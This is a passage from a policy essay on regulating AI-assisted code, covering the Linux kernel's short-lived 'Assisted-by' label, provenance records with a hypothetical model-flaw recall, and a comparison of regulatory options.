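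The cost of wider rules depends heavily on what they require. Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes a week. If each took half an hour to review, reviewing them all would take 650 hours, or about 16 engineers working full time. If a rule covered only critical changes, and those were 5% of the total, one engineer could review them in less than a week. Stripe has chosen to review every change, but a law requiring every company to do the same would be expensive.

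Crop regulation also shows how costs can favor large companies. The Breakthrough Institute puts the average cost of developing and authorizing a new biotech trait at $115 million, with 38% going to regulatory science, registration and regulatory affairs. Large companies filed about 77% of the US petitions for transgenic products in the years it examined. The cost figure comes from the four largest biotech companies, whose spending may not be typical, and a software record would cost far less than years of field trials. Still, requiring outside certification of every AI-assisted program could drive out small developers while barely affecting the largest ones.

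### How the Linux kernel gave up its AI label

A rule about using AI to build software is hard to enforce if nobody can tell from the code that a developer broke it. The best evidence of how voluntary labels for AI-assisted code work comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones.

At a summit in 2025, kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI. He promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy appeared with Linux 7.0 in April 2026 and called for an "Assisted-by" line in each AI-assisted change, giving the agent's name and the model version.

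By July, maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, were arguing about the labeling rule. Jeff Layton complained that not everyone followed it and that it gave AI companies free advertising (quoted in Stoakes, 2026, in *Documentation*). Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, pointed out that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are secret (quoted in Chehab, 2026, in *Documentation*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep the label because he said he needed it to review AI-assisted changes differently (writing as greg k-h, in *Documentation*).

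The compromise was to replace the model's name with "LLM" (large language model). Corbet (2026) circulated the change in *coding-assistants*, although he was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He reported that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting changes. A mid-2026 copy of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* includes the shorter label. Kroah-Hartman could still learn what he wanted to know from the label, but nobody could use it any longer to trace a flaw to a particular model.

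In October, Levin proposed dropping the label. Linuxiac reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had the label, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, argued that clear expectations are useful even if some people disregard them. By November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the label, but it still requires a person to review all AI-generated code, sign the contribution and take full responsibility for it.

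The project has also started checking more of the code with AI. Developers now run several advanced models on each proposed change, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused later defects in the kernel. It quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change, but would put this in the cover letter, the message that accompanies a set of changes and usually stays outside the code's permanent history. In September, Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that the label could have shown whether AI was responsible, but too many labels were probably missing for that.

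Linux's experience is strong evidence against relying on thousands of contributors from different employers to label their own work without enforcement. It is weaker evidence about companies, because they control their programmers' computers and can have an AI agent create the record. During the July discussion, kernel developer Konstantin Ryabitsev found it easy to teach an agent to note whether it had helped with design, code or tests.

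Regulators could also check a company's records without being able to recognize AI-written code. They could compare the company's records of where its code came from with AI vendors' bills and the logs of its AI agents, much as a tax inspector compares a restaurant's accounts with bank statements and suppliers' invoices. These checks might still miss code that a programmer pastes in from a chatbot on a personal phone.

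### A provenance record and a recall

A useful *provenance record* has to say more than "LLM". An agency might keep this one for part of calculator B, with invented names:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program and version | Benefits calculator B, version 2.3 |
| Code covered | Login and session files |
| Fingerprint of the code | A number computed from the files, which changes if anyone edits them |
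| Agent | ExampleAgent 7 |
| Model | ExampleModel 4.1 |
| Date written | 12 January 2027 |
| Material supplied | Agency security standard, 2026 edition |
| Tests | 212 passed, from a test set written by people |
| Human review | R. Silva, all files, 14 January 2027 |
| Later changes | None |
| Source of this record | Created by the agent, signed by the agency's build server |

The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already record some of this. Since 2023, CycloneDX has let developers describe how they made a component, and SPDX added sections on builds and AI models in 2024. Their AI sections mainly describe models that are part of a product, so developers would need to agree on a standard way to link code to a model that wrote it but isn't in the product.

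Suppose five models each wrote the login code for 200 of the 1,000 programs. In March, a security researcher finds that ExampleModel 4.1 usually omits the check for expired logins. A recall could work like this:

1. The model's vendor or a regulator warns developers, giving the model version, the dates and the kind of code affected.
2. Each organization searches its provenance records. Complete records would identify 200 programs.
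3. The organizations test those programs for the flaw, since some developers may have corrected it already.
4. They repair the faulty programs, tell their customers and add the repair to the record.

If each test takes a day, the search reduces the work from 1,000 days to 200. The record can't reveal the original flaw or prove that any of the 200 programs has it.

Missing records reduce the benefit. Suppose one program in five has no record, whichever model wrote it. A search for ExampleModel 4.1 would then find only 160 of the 200 programs it wrote. To find the other 40, the organizations would also have to test all 200 programs without records. That makes 360 tests, still far fewer than testing all 1,000 programs. If records were as patchy as Linux's labels, most programs would have to be tested anyway.

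A false entry is more dangerous than a missing one. If 40 affected programs have records naming a different model, they will look safe and nobody will have a reason to test them. A digital signature shows which organization's system created a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the original record was true. Penalties for false records would help, as would having the agent fill in the model's name automatically. Organizations should also treat a missing entry as "unknown" rather than "no AI".

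Not all records should be public. After a warning about ExampleModel 4.1, attackers could use a public list of the programs it wrote to decide where to begin. Developers could keep the records themselves and show them to customers and regulators when needed.

### Comparing the options

A government that wants to do something about build-time AI has at least five options:

| Option | Effect on a wrong income limit in B | Effect on a flaw shared by many programs | Main weakness |
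|---|---|---|---|
| Define "AI system" more widely | Requires testing if B's use is high-risk | Requires documentation, one product at a time | Covers too much software, but not A |
| Allow only approved tools | Little | May exclude models with known flaws | Pushes developers toward the same few models |
| Require provenance records | Little until someone finds the error | Helps people find affected programs | False and missing entries |
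| Require human approval of critical changes | May catch it before release | May catch it in some programs | Reviewers run out of time |
| Rely on liability alone | In the EU, usually no compensation under product liability law | Compensates some victims | Acts only after harm, and victims need evidence |

A wider definition would do the most to settle B's legal status. But it would make the law depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code, even though A could have the same wrong limit and refuse the same households. It would also give agencies a reason to hide their use of a model.

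A list of approved tools makes sense when a government distrusts a particular supplier or needs to keep secret code away from outside services. But it has a serious disadvantage as a general safety measure, because if it moves all 1,000 teams from five models to one, a single tendency of that model can affect every program.

Relying on liability alone interferes least with how developers work, and it gives them a strong incentive to prevent faults that are likely to injure someone they would have to compensate. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability is sometimes inadequate by itself, as with pollution. It is particularly weak for benefits, because each household's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit and the agency doesn't lose customers when it makes mistakes.

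Records and human approval work better together than alone, because approval can stop an error before release and records help people find errors that approval missed. The rule should define "critical" broadly enough to include eligibility rules for benefits, which the Defense Department's instruction probably doesn't do. Reviewers would also need enough time and the source material.

For B, the agency should therefore have a benefits specialist approve each changed eligibility rule, test the calculator as thoroughly as it would test A, and keep a record of the model. Requiring records for ordinary business software is harder to justify until researchers have measured how often the same model puts the same serious flaw in different companies' products. If such flaws prove rare, the duty should stay limited to software whose failure could seriously harm people.
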